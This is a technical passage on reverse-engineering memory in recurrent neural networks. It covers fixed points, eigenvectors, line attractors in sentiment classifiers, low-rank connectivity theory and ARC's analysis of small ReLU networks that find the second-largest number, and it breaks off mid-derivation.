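A network can hold information without a slow direction. If J has first row (0, 5) and second row (0, 0), both eigenvalues are zero, yet an input of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0) after one step and disappears after two. A longer chain of units can delay a value for as many steps as it has links. If the output uses a value after exactly k steps, the useful vector is (Jᵀ)ᵏ v, where v is the row of V for that output. In the first example with v = (1, 0), this vector is (1, 5) for one step and (1, 7.5) for two, and it approaches the left eigenvector (1, 10) as the delay grows.

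*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies linear continuous-time networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights has a single slow direction, and the input and readout weights both point along it. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a similar solution. Penalising activity instead of weights favours chain-like networks that amplify the number just before the output needs it. In these networks, the most active directions were not the ones in which a push would most change the output. These networks were also the most sensitive to noise. So left and right eigenvectors may well be nearly parallel in an ordinary trained network, but this needs checking.

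### Lines of fixed points in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to read reviews word by word and judge whether they were positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 slow points arranged along a curve. At these points, the slowest direction had a decay time of around 1,000 words, and the next two had decay times of about 100. An average review had about 175 words. Over that length, a change in the network's state along the slowest direction keeps 84% of its size, and a change along the next two keeps about 17%.

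Positive and negative words gave dot products of opposite sign with the left eigenvector of the slowest direction, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve, which was aligned with the readout. Since the eigenvalue is close to 1, the expansion reduces to r multiplied by the sum of l · G x over all the words so far. The network therefore keeps a running total as the position of the hidden state on the curve, an arrangement known as a line attractor.

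*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) found the same mechanism with more than two classes. For three classes, the slow points filled a triangle, and the networks added up evidence along two slow directions. In general, N classes needed N − 1 dimensions, because the networks tracked only the relative evidence for each class.

A line attractor stores a continuous quantity, so its Jacobian has one eigenvalue close to 1, whose right eigenvector points to neighbouring fixed points. The latch with weight 2 instead stores its bit in which of two stable fixed points it occupies. Its slope at either point is only 0.166, so small displacements die out quickly. Looking for eigenvalues near 1 can therefore miss a working discrete memory.

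The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a line of fixed points rarely survives a change to the weights. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two continuous-time ReLU units that each receive a constant input of 1 and inhibit each other with weight −1. Every state on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point, with eigenvalues 0 and −2. If both weights become −1.01, the only fixed points left are attractors at the two ends and a saddle at about (0.4975, 0.4975), so the circuit now stores one bit. But the saddle's unstable eigenvalue is only 0.01, so a small displacement from it takes 100 time units to grow by a factor of e, and the circuit still works as a continuous memory on a task lasting ten time units. If both weights become −0.99 instead, a single attractor remains and the stored value slowly drifts towards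 it.

### Where one linear system is not enough

Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted the LSTM's next hidden state from the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point, with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over many steps, so the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearised network did poorly because of approximation errors, not because the task needs a nonlinear model.

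A running total also ignores word order, so it cannot account for "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that words like "not" and "extremely" push the hidden state off the line. This changes G and therefore the effect of the next word. In a GRU, another common gated network, the state returned to the line over five to ten steps. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found such words by computing G after each of the 10,000 most common words and comparing it with G on the line. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation in the displaced states. The two directions in which the hidden state varied most overall did not capture them, so a standard plot of the network's activity would not have shown them.

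### The Jacobian switching model

The fixed-point method has two practical problems. It does not specify which fixed point to use for a given hidden state, and its errors become too large after a step or two. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo address both by training the network together with a linear approximation of it (*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, 2021).

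Their model adds a second state, a, and a small feedforward network E, the expansion network. At each step, E takes the previous value of a and returns an expansion point e, which should be a fixed or slow point of the recurrent network. The new state is

a(t) = e + J(e) (a(t−1) − e) + G(e) (x(t) − x*)

J and G come from the recurrent network's own weights, so E is the only extra part to train. The system is linear around each expansion point but can switch to another one at every step. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

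- the recurrent network's error on the task;
- the switching system's error on the same task;
- the squared distance between e and F(e), which pushes the expansion points towards fixed points;
- the squared distance between a and h, which keeps the two systems together.

For a 3-bit flip-flop task, the weights were 3, 1, 100 and 10. The third weight is large because an expansion point that isn't close to a fixed point would be of little use for the analysis.

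After training, E gives an expansion point for any state, so no separate search is needed. The errors are also much smaller. On the flip-flop task with a 100-unit GRU, the usual method had a mean relative error of 0.29, even though it restarted from the true hidden state at every step. The switching system had an error of 0.036 over whole 25-step trials, without restarting from the true state during the trial.

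### Which inputs can change three stored bits

Smith and colleagues then used left eigenvectors to explain how the flip-flop network overwrites its bits. They had coded each pulse as two numbers, (1, 0) for −1 and (0, 1) for +1, with (0, 0) for no pulse. The coding matters because G x is linear in x. If a channel carried a single number, the effect of −1 would be the opposite of the effect of +1, so one pulse could not write a bit while the other did nothing.

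Three channels, each carrying pulses of +1 or −1, give six possible single pulses. At each of the eight expansion points, one for each memory, Smith and colleagues multiplied the top nine left eigenvectors by the six effective inputs to get a 9 × 6 table. Only the columns for pulses that would flip a bit differed appreciably from zero. When the stored bits were (−1, 1, −1), those pulses were +1 on the first channel, −1 on the second and +1 on the third. The columns for the opposite pulses, which repeat the stored bits, were essentially zero. Across all eight memories, 24 of the 48 combinations of memory and pulse write something, and these are the task's 24 one-bit transitions.

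The products for repeated pulses have to vanish because displacements along the slowest directions hardly fade. Anything a repeated pulse wrote there would stay and pull the state away from the correct memory. The same pulse can write in one state and do nothing in another because both J and G change with the expansion point, whereas in a single linear system its effect would not depend on the state. A zero product does not show whether the effective input is tiny or merely orthogonal to the left eigenvectors. Comparing the lengths of G x for the six pulses would distinguish these cases.

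These results describe the co-trained network, which differs from an ordinary one. A GRU trained on its own had stable fixed points at the eight memories and saddles between them. After co-training, all eight were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and the points between them were marginally stable too. The same thing happened when co-training started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. The method therefore can't be used to explain an existing flip-flop network without changing it. (On a task that required adding up a continuous input, co-training left the fixed points much as they were.)

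The change probably makes the approximation more accurate because a pulse can move the state to the next memory without a strong pull back. It may also weaken the protection against noise that makes discrete memory useful. An eigenvalue of 0.975 gives a decay time of 39.5 steps, longer than the 25-step trials, so noise along that direction would persist. Smith and colleagues suggest that the new structure might improve robustness but did not test this.

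### Fixed points in intent classifiers

In intent detection, a network reads a request such as "What is the weather forecast for Garrison" and decides what the user wants. One might expect one attractor per intent. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, searched for fixed points in networks trained on SNIPS, a dataset with seven intents, starting from more than 25,000 hidden states. With zero input, they found fewer attractors than intents in every network they listed:

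| Network | Hidden units | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Other saddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The three attractors in the 16-unit GRU cannot hold seven intents separately, yet the hidden states at the ends of sentences formed seven clear clusters, and each row of the readout matrix pointed towards one of them. This is probably possible because the network has to answer only once, at the end of a sentence, so the clusters do not need to be resting states. If the network kept running without input, some of the seven answers would presumably merge.

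The geometry also differs from that of the sentiment networks. The N − 1 rule predicts six dimensions for seven intents, but four or five often accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used J to classify the fixed points but did not measure how words act through G and the left eigenvectors, so it is still unclear how a word moves the state towards one cluster rather than another.

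Storing an intent and reading it out can fail separately. ATIS is a dataset of flight enquiries in which one intent makes up almost 74% of the examples. A GRU trained on it grouped requests for flight numbers reasonably well, but the readout row for the flight-number intent pointed in a rather different direction, and the network recognised only a quarter of these requests.

### A stable state's Jacobian cannot describe a jump

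At an attractor, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has modulus below 1. The linear approximation therefore predicts that the effect of a pulse of any size will die out, so it cannot predict a bit flip.

When the latch is at rest at −0.9575, G = 1 − h² = 0.083. If it then receives an input of 2 for one step, the approximation predicts that the unit moves to −0.791 and returns to −0.9575. The real unit moves past zero to 0.085 and continues to 0.9575. In the approximation, reaching zero would take an input of 11.5, six times the true threshold of 1.915, and the unit would still return to its old value. The switching model avoids this error only because E can change the expansion point after the pulse.

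The linear approximation can also mislead along very slow directions. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a system behaves like its linear approximation close to a fixed point, but it does not apply if an eigenvalue has modulus exactly 1. The neglected nonlinear terms then determine whether the stored value stays or drifts. If the modulus is just below 1, the theorem applies, but perhaps only in a very small region. Step 6 of the procedure therefore matters most for the directions that seem to hold a memory.

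To study a jump between two memories, one can instead linearise at the saddle between them. Near the saddle, the sign of l · δ determines which memory the state moves towards, where l is the left eigenvector for the unstable direction and δ is the displacement from the saddle. The vector l is therefore perpendicular to the boundary between the two memories at the saddle. For example, if the Jacobian at a saddle has first row (2, 3) and second row (0, 0.5), the unstable right eigenvector is (1, 0) and its left eigenvector is (1, 2). A displacement of (−1, 1) seems to point towards the memory on the negative side, but its dot product with (1, 2) is 1, so the state moves towards the positive side. After one step, the displacement is (1, 0.5).

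## Predicting memory states from the structure of the weights

A low-rank recurrent matrix makes resting states easier to find in both tanh and ReLU networks. A few numbers then determine the whole hidden state, and solving a few equations in the weights gives the memories.

### A one-bit latch spread over many units

A matrix of rank one is a column vector multiplied by a row vector:

W = m nᵀ / N

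Here m and n have one entry per unit. The recurrent input to the units is W h = κ m, where

κ = n · h / N

So the old state affects the next one only through the single number κ. Without input or bias, the new value of unit i is tanh(mᵢ κ). Putting this into the definition of κ gives

κ(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(mᵢ κ(t−1))

Now let every mᵢ be 1 or −1, and let n = 2m. Since tanh(−κ) = −tanh(κ), every term in the sum equals 2 tanh(κ), and the fixed points satisfy

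κ = 2 tanh(κ)

This is the same equation as for the one-unit latch with weight 2, with κ in place of 2h. Its solutions are 0 and about ±1.915. In one memory, each unit rests at 0.9575 times its own mᵢ, and in the other, every unit has the opposite sign.

With four units and m = (1, −1, 1, 1), every entry of W is 0.5 or −0.5. Each unit's weight on itself is 0.5, but a unit needs a self-weight above 1 to hold a bit alone, so this bit depends on the connections between units. Silencing one unit changes the equation to κ = 1.5 tanh(κ), which moves the memories to κ = ±1.288. Silencing two gives κ = tanh(κ), whose only solution is 0, so the bit is lost. In a network of any size, this latch can hold its bit as long as more than half of its units are active.

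The Jacobian at either memory has one nonzero eigenvalue, 0.166, the same as for the single unit. The corresponding left eigenvector is n in every state, so a displacement of the hidden state perpendicular to n disappears after one step. An input of size u along m changes the update to κ(t) = 2 tanh(κ(t−1) + u), so a sustained input flips the bit if its size exceeds 0.533, as before.

A weak input at right angles to n hardly changes κ, but a strong one can still disrupt the memories by saturating the units. In the four-unit example, the constant input (1, 1, 1, −1) is at right angles to n and changes the equation to κ = tanh(κ + 1) + tanh(κ − 1). Its only solution is κ = 0, so the two memories merge while the input lasts.

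### Structure hidden among random weights

In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied large continuous-time tanh networks whose recurrent matrix is the sum of m nᵀ/N and a random matrix whose entries have standard deviation g/√N. If g is not too large, the network has two memories when the overlap m · n / N exceeds 1. This overlap is the slope of the κ equation at zero and the only nonzero eigenvalue of m nᵀ/N. A large enough input along n removes one of the two memories and so sets the bit.

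The structured weights can be much smaller than the random ones. With 1,000 units, the latch above has structured entries of ±0.002. If g is 0.9, the random entries have a standard deviation of 0.028, about 14 times as large, so someone reading the matrix entry by entry would probably see only noise. The theory still predicts two memories, because the structured weights all push the state in the same direction while the effects of the random ones largely cancel.

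Strengthening the random part lowers κ and eventually makes the units fluctuate chaotically. If the structure is strong enough, κ keeps its sign despite these fluctuations, so the network can still hold a bit even though its units never settle. These results assume that the random part is independent of m and n, which may not be true after training.

### Several bits, and populations of units

A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such products, and the network then has R numbers κ₁ to κ_R:

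κᵣ(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ tanh( Σₛ mᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ κₛ(t−1) + uᵢ )

where uᵢ is the input and bias that reach unit i. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, derive the continuous-time form, which has the same fixed points under constant input. Like the equation above, it is exact for any number of units.

A higher rank does not necessarily give more memories. Suppose the entries of the vectors come from a single Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and the eigenvalues of W are real and distinct. In a large network, each eigenvalue above 1 then produces a pair of fixed points, but only the pair for the largest eigenvalue is stable, so the network stores one bit whatever its rank. With eigenvalues of 3 and 2, for example, the pair for 2 is unstable in the direction of the other pair, where the continuous-time Jacobian has an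 eigenvalue of 3/2 − 1 = 0.5.

To store more, the units have to form several populations, groups whose weights come from different distributions. The smallest example again has four units. Take

m⁽¹⁾ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and m⁽²⁾ = (1, 1, −1, −1)

with each n twice the matching m. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that κ₁ + κ₂ and κ₁ − κ₂ each follow the latch equation independently. Both can rest at 1.915 or −1.915, which makes four memories: (±1.915, 0) and (0, ±1.915) in terms of κ₁ and κ₂. Including the saddles and the repeller at zero, there are nine fixed points, as with two unconnected latches. In this case W shows why, since the first two units have no connections to the last two.

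The eigenvalues don't reveal this. Both nonzero eigenvalues of W are 2, but a weight matrix built from Gaussian vectors can have the same ones, and the theory for infinitely many units then predicts a continuous ring of resting states. In Beiran and colleagues' simulations of finite networks, usually only two points on that ring were stable, and the state drifted slowly towards one of them.

The four-unit example is a small Hopfield network, a classical memory model that stores each pattern by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights. Beiran and colleagues show that the low-rank equations also cover these networks. They simulated a noisier version with three stored patterns and found six stable states, one for each pattern and one for its negative. When they made the weights stronger, eight mixtures of the three patterns also became stable, although the network had not stored them.

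Having several populations can create memories even in a rank-one network whose only nonzero eigenvalue is negative. Beiran and colleagues give an example with two equally large populations, whose overlaps between m and n are −10 and 4.5. The eigenvalue is the average, −2.75, but the continuous-time network has three stable states, one at zero and one on either side. The first population has larger entries in m, so it saturates sooner. Its negative feedback is stronger near zero, and the second population's positive feedback is stronger further out.

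### Applying the theory to a given network

1. Compute the singular value decomposition W = Σ sᵣ uᵣ vᵣᵀ and look for a gap between the large and small singular values sᵣ.
2. Keep the R largest terms, put the reduced matrix into the network and run the task. If the network fails, increase R.
3. Set m⁽ʳ⁾ = √N uᵣ and n⁽ʳ⁾ = √N sᵣ vᵣ.
4. Solve the R equations for their fixed points, starting from a grid of values of κ.
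5. Compute the hidden state that belongs to each solution, start the full network there and check that it stays.

Recorded activity is a poor substitute for the first two steps. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, found that activity in low-rank networks stays low-dimensional only if the noisy inputs are also low-dimensional. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) reports that activity is even suppressed in the directions of the low-rank structure when such networks receive high-dimensional disturbances. Conversely, a network with low-dimensional activity may have a high-rank weight matrix, as several trained networks do.

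### The low-rank change that training makes

Training usually starts from random weights, which have full rank. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) therefore split the trained weight matrix W into its initial value W₀ and the change ΔW, so that W = W₀ + ΔW. They trained 256-unit tanh networks, without restricting the rank, on a two-channel flip-flop task and on two tasks that required comparing or selecting signals. They then kept W₀, replaced ΔW with its few largest singular terms and measured the error.

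Starting from W₀ = 0, the flip-flop network needed only two terms, one per channel. With random initial weights, the three tasks needed between 2 and 10. The change is much simpler than the full weight matrix, but the network still doesn't reduce to a few equations, because its weights include the full-rank W₀.

The trained network also depends on W₀. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW alone, performance fell sharply unless W₀ was very weak. Training had adapted ΔW to the particular W₀ it started from, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's assumption that the two are independent does not hold. For a linear network that learns to turn a constant input into a given output, Schuessler and colleagues calculated to first order that shuffling reduces the output to (1 − g²)² of its target, or 41% at g = 0.6. Anyone who wants to analyse ΔW should therefore save the initial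 weights, or at least the random seed.

### Operative dimensions

If W₀ is unknown, one has to reduce the whole matrix, and singular values are then a poor guide to which connections matter for memory. For example, in a network of three units, suppose unit 1 is a latch with weight 2 on itself, and unit 3 feeds unit 2 with weight 5 but never receives any input. The nonzero singular values are 5 and 2. Keeping only the largest removes the latch, which holds the memory, and retains the connection from unit 3, which carries no signal.

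Something similar happened in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, where Krause, Cook and colleagues trained 100-unit tanh networks to add up one of two noisy signals, selected by a context input, and report the sign of the total. With only the 60 largest singular terms of its recurrent weights, one network brought two kinds of trial to different end states. Adding the 61st term sent both to the same end state. That term changed the dynamics only slightly, but it did so where the trajectories start to separate.

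Krause and colleagues instead look for operative dimensions, directions whose removal most changes the network's next step.

1. Choose states along the average trajectories of the task. They used more than 100.
2. At each state, find the unit vector a for which replacing W with W − a aᵀW changes the next state most.
3. Scale each vector by the change it causes, collect the vectors as columns of one matrix, and take that matrix's left singular vectors q₁, q₂ and so on.
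4. Rebuild the weights from the first k of these as Σ q qᵀ W, and run the task.

Step 2 has a simple solution. The change in the next state is proportional to |a · W h|, so the best a points along the recurrent input W h. The method thus finds the main directions of the recurrent input in the states that the task visits. In the three-unit example, W h is never anything but a multiple of (1, 0, 0), and a single operative dimension keeps the latch. (A second version removes directions from the rows of W, which determine what the network reads from its old state.)

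The choice of states matters. Dimensions computed from random states worked much worse, and a reduced matrix may fail in regions where no states were sampled. Krause and colleagues found that dimensions computed from one context did not support the task in the other context, but dimensions computed from trials with one answer largely worked for trials with the other answer. So for a memory task, the sample should include every stored value and the transitions between them.

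### How much of the matrix a task needs

High rank may also serve a function. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained agents to stop at a reward on a track, often without a visible cue, by adding up their speed over time. The two largest singular terms tracked location. When the speed changed suddenly, their estimate was wrong, and the many smaller terms corrected it one step later.

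| Study and task | Matrix reduced, and how | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Schuessler and colleagues, flip-flop, W₀ = 0 | ΔW, by singular value | 2 of 256 |
| Same study, three tasks, random W₀ | ΔW, by singular value | 2 to 10 of 256 |
| Same study, film reviews (LSTM) | ΔW, by singular value | 10 of 256 |
| Same study, film reviews (LSTM) | W, by singular value | more than half of 256 |
| Krause and colleagues, signal selection | W, by singular value | 88 of 100 |
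| Same study, signal selection | W, by operative dimension | 15 (columns) or 27 (rows) of 100 |
| Same study, sine waves | W, by singular value | 86 of 100 |
| Same study, sine waves | W, by operative dimension | 29 (columns) or 41 (rows) of 100 |
| Hawes and Nolan, finding a reward | W, by singular value | 5 for over 75% of rewards, 224 for over 99% |

The studies define success differently, so only large differences between their results are informative. Hawes and Nolan ordered directions by singular value, which probably inflates the number that seem necessary. But cutting the inputs from the weak terms to either of the two main ones quickly reduced uncued rewards to zero, so the weak terms did contribute to performance. Their task also stores a continuous location, where errors accumulate. A discrete memory has attractors that remove small errors, so it may need fewer directions, though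 only the flip-flop result here tests this directly.

It is also unclear how typical any one trained matrix is. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* that training yields one of a vast number of solutions to the task.

### Why single weights can mislead

A weight describes the effect of one unit on another after one step, but the effect over several steps can be different. Suppose unit A feeds unit B with weight 0.5 and unit C with weight 1, and C feeds B with weight −0.5. If the units are linear, a one-step pulse of size 1 to A moves B by 0.5 after one step and by −0.5 after two. A constant input to A has no lasting effect on B, despite the positive weight between them.

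To account for such paths, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, use the resolvent. Let A now be the matrix of all weights in the network, including those from the inputs and to the outputs, and λ its largest eigenvalue modulus. The resolvent is

R = (I − αA/λ)⁻¹ = I + αA/λ + (αA/λ)² + …

The k-th power of A multiplies the weights along each path of k connections and sums the products over all such paths. The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes the sum converge by shrinking the contribution of long paths. Sharma and colleagues set it to 0.8. For sequences of L steps, they kept only the powers from 2 to L + 1, since paths of other lengths cannot link an input to the final output. In the notation used for the plain network, the input-to-output part of Aᵏ is V Wᵏ⁻² U, which describes how inputs that arrive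 k − 2 steps before the end affect the final output.

The networks had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. They were trained on noisy inputs in four groups to output the group averages, or differences, sums or products of those averages. The table gives the correlation with the best possible input-output map for each task, averaged over ten networks.

| Task | Recurrent matrix | Resolvent, input to output |
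|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Differences | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Sums | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Products | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The comparison is somewhat biased against the recurrent matrix W because hidden units have no natural order. W could contain four clean groups and still correlate poorly with a map from inputs to outputs. The product V U, which uses only the shortest paths, would have been a stronger baseline. In a second experiment, which is more informative about timing, Sharma and colleagues presented the signal only at every other step, with noise in between. The group structure appeared clearly in the path lengths that matched the signal steps and only faintly in the others.

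Adding up products of weights is correct only for a linear network. In the one-unit latch with weight 2, the recurrent part of the sum at α = 0.8 is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, which does not show that the latch has two memories. Using the Jacobian at a resting state instead of W gives 1/(1 − 0.166) = 1.2. This correctly describes how much feedback amplifies the effect of a small, lasting input at that state, but it cannot predict a flip from one memory to the other. In the rank-one latch spread over many units, longer paths add no new information because W² = 2W, so every higher power is a multiple of W. Finding the memories still requires solving κ = 2 tanh(κ).

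## Working out a small ReLU network from its weights

Low-rank methods replace a large matrix with a few numbers, but in a very small network one can follow every weight and try to derive the network's accuracy from the weights alone. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for this kind of analysis. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest of these that it believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

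The network's answer is discrete, but the quantities it stores are real numbers. If the first two numbers are 0.5 and 1.2, for example, the answer is position 1 when the last number is 0.3, position 3 when it is 0.8, and position 2 when it is 2. The network therefore has to keep both values or something equivalent.

### The equations and the rescaling

With one number x(t) arriving per step, the network computes

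h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + U x(t)), with h(0) = 0

y = V h(n)

and its answer is the position of the largest entry of y. Here U is a single column. A network with d units that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters, which gives 10 for two units and two numbers, 32 for four units and three numbers, and 432 for 16 units and ten numbers.

These networks have no biases, so doubling every input doubles every hidden state and output and leaves the answer unchanged. This scaling also rules out a memory like the latch. If h* is a fixed point at zero input, so is every positive multiple of h*, which means no nonzero fixed point can attract all nearby states. Searching for isolated attractors would therefore reveal little about these networks.

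The individual weights mean little until one fixes the scale of each unit. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). One can therefore multiply all the weights into a unit by c and divide all the weights out of it by c, and the outputs do not change. The unit's weight on itself stays the same because it is both incoming and outgoing. For example, a unit with input weight 0.5 and output weight 3 is equivalent to one with input weight 1 and output weight 1.5, provided its connections with other units change accordingly. ARC chooses c for each unit so that its input weight becomes 1 or −1. Weights that looked arbitrary then often turn out to be close to simple values. (The trick does not work for tanh units, whose response is not proportional to their input.)

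### The network with ten parameters

After rescaling, the smallest network has U = (1, −1) and a recurrent matrix with rows (−p, q) and (r, −s). In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The readout weights from unit 1 to output 1 and from unit 2 to output 2 are positive, and the others are negative.

A positive first number x₁ gives the hidden state (x₁, 0), and a negative one gives (0, −x₁). The state thus holds the number exactly, and its sign determines which unit is active. If x₁ is positive, the second number turns the state into

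h = (ReLU(x₂ − p x₁), ReLU(r x₁ − x₂))

so the two units compare the numbers in opposite directions. Let Δ be the second output minus the first. It equals B h₂ − A h₁, where A and B are differences of readout weights and both are positive. The network answers "position 2" when Δ is positive, which is correct when x₂ is the smaller number. The plane of possible inputs splits into six regions, and Δ is linear in each:

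| x₁ | x₂ | Active units | Δ | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below p x₁ | 2 | B(r x₁ − x₂) | always |
| positive | between p x₁ and r x₁ | both | (Ap + Br) x₁ − (A + B) x₂ | nearly always |
| positive | above r x₁ | 1 | −A(x₂ − p x₁) | always |
| negative | below q x₁ | 2 | B(s x₁ − x₂) | always |
| negative | between q x₁ and s x₁ | both | (Aq + Bs) x₁ − (A + B) x₂ | nearly always |
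| negative | above s x₁ | 1 | −A(x₂ − q x₁) | always |

The network can make errors only where both units are active, because only those regions contain the line x₁ = x₂. To be right everywhere in such a region, it needs equal coefficients for x₁ and x₂. For positive x₁, this means A(1 − p) = B(r − 1).

The values A = B = 2, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2 satisfy the condition. The inputs 1 and 1.04 then give the state (0.24, 0.16), so Δ = −0.16 and the network correctly outputs position 1. With r = 1.3, the same inputs give the state (0.24, 0.26), so Δ = 0.04 and the network outputs the wrong position. The coefficients are now 4.2 and 4, so the network is wrong whenever x₂ is between 1 and 1.05 times x₁.

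In the trained network, the two coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, in both regions. The boundary between the two answers is then a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, which makes an angle of half that, in radians, with the line x₁ = x₂. Adding the two regions gives a total angle of 1/2,048 in which the network errs. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is

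1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. If all four recurrent weights have size 1, the regions with two active units disappear. If the readout weights are also 1 and −1, the network is always right.

### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

The 1 in 13,000 figure is a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its structure rather than from a sample of its answers. Such estimates can be poor. For example, 10% accuracy is a mechanistic estimate for a network that chooses among ten positions, and it requires no analysis. ARC judges estimates in two ways. The first compares an estimate's mean squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The derivation does much better here because it takes a handful of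 operations, while detecting an error rate of 1 in 13,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of trials.

The other is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) introduced with a small logic circuit. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip, so the 256 outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. This explanation adds 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate, but it lowers the surprise of the outputs to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other half. Checking this gate by gate adds 23 bits but leaves no surprise in the outputs, because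 a statement or its negation is always true.

The total surprise is therefore the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. ARC says that it fully understands a network when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For the ten-parameter network, the count is as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
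- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each region with one active unit;
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

That makes about 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimisation, since training probably had to tune the coefficients to be nearly equal. The bounds on p, q, r and s already imply the four comparisons in the second item, so leaving out those comparisons would reduce the total to about 36 bits.

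### Why checking every region does not scale

Two units and two numbers give six regions. If each further number split every region into three, a two-unit network reading ten numbers would have 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 regions. With 16 units, a new number can split a region into 17 or more pieces, since each unit may switch on or off at a different value. Ten numbers could then produce about 2 × 17⁹ ≈ 240 billion regions.

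An explanation that used one bit per region would be 240 billion bits long. The 432 weights take up only 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, and optimisation cannot have put more information into them than that. Using the explanation to estimate accuracy would also take more computation than sampling. Running the network on ten thousand random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications, less than one per region, and is enough to estimate an accuracy of about 95% to within roughly 0.2 percentage points.

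ARC already needed another approach for the network with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC still analyzed linear regions, but used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat several of them together. This produced two mechanistic estimates, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and which roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding. The analysis again led to a better network built by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

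### A running maximum in two units

The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Guessing would give 10%. Instead of listing regions, ARC looked for groups of units that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. After rescaling, two units (numbers 2 and 4 in ARC's numbering) form such a group. Calling their values a and b, and rounding the weights to whole numbers, the update is

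a′ = ReLU(a + b)

b′ = ReLU(x − a − b)

The sum a + b is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. To prove this by induction, suppose a + b equals the maximum M before x arrives. Then a′ = M, because M is never negative, and b′ = ReLU(x − M) = max(x, M) − M. Their sum is max(x, M), the new maximum. Unit a therefore holds the maximum from one step earlier, and unit b holds how much the latest input raised it.

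On the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the circuit gives:

| Input | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The eigenvalues of the recurrent weights don't show this memory, because it depends on which units are active. The two-unit matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its square is zero, so both its eigenvalues are zero, and a linear network with these weights would forget everything after two steps. In the ReLU network, b is inactive when x is below the maximum, and the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). One of its eigenvalues is 1, so the maximum stays. When x sets a new maximum, both units are active and the Jacobian is the full matrix, which erases the old maximum within two steps.

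As in other continuous memories, nothing corrects an error in the stored maximum. If the weight from a to itself were 0.98 instead of 1, a stored maximum would shrink by 15% over eight steps. The real weights are only approximately whole numbers, so such errors may contribute to the network's mistakes.

### Leaving one number out

Three further units build on the running maximum. All three have an input weight of −1. Calling them c, d and e (ARC's units 6, 7 and 1), their approximate updates are

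c′ = ReLU(a − x)

d′ = ReLU(a + b − x)

e′ = ReLU(a + b + c − d − x)

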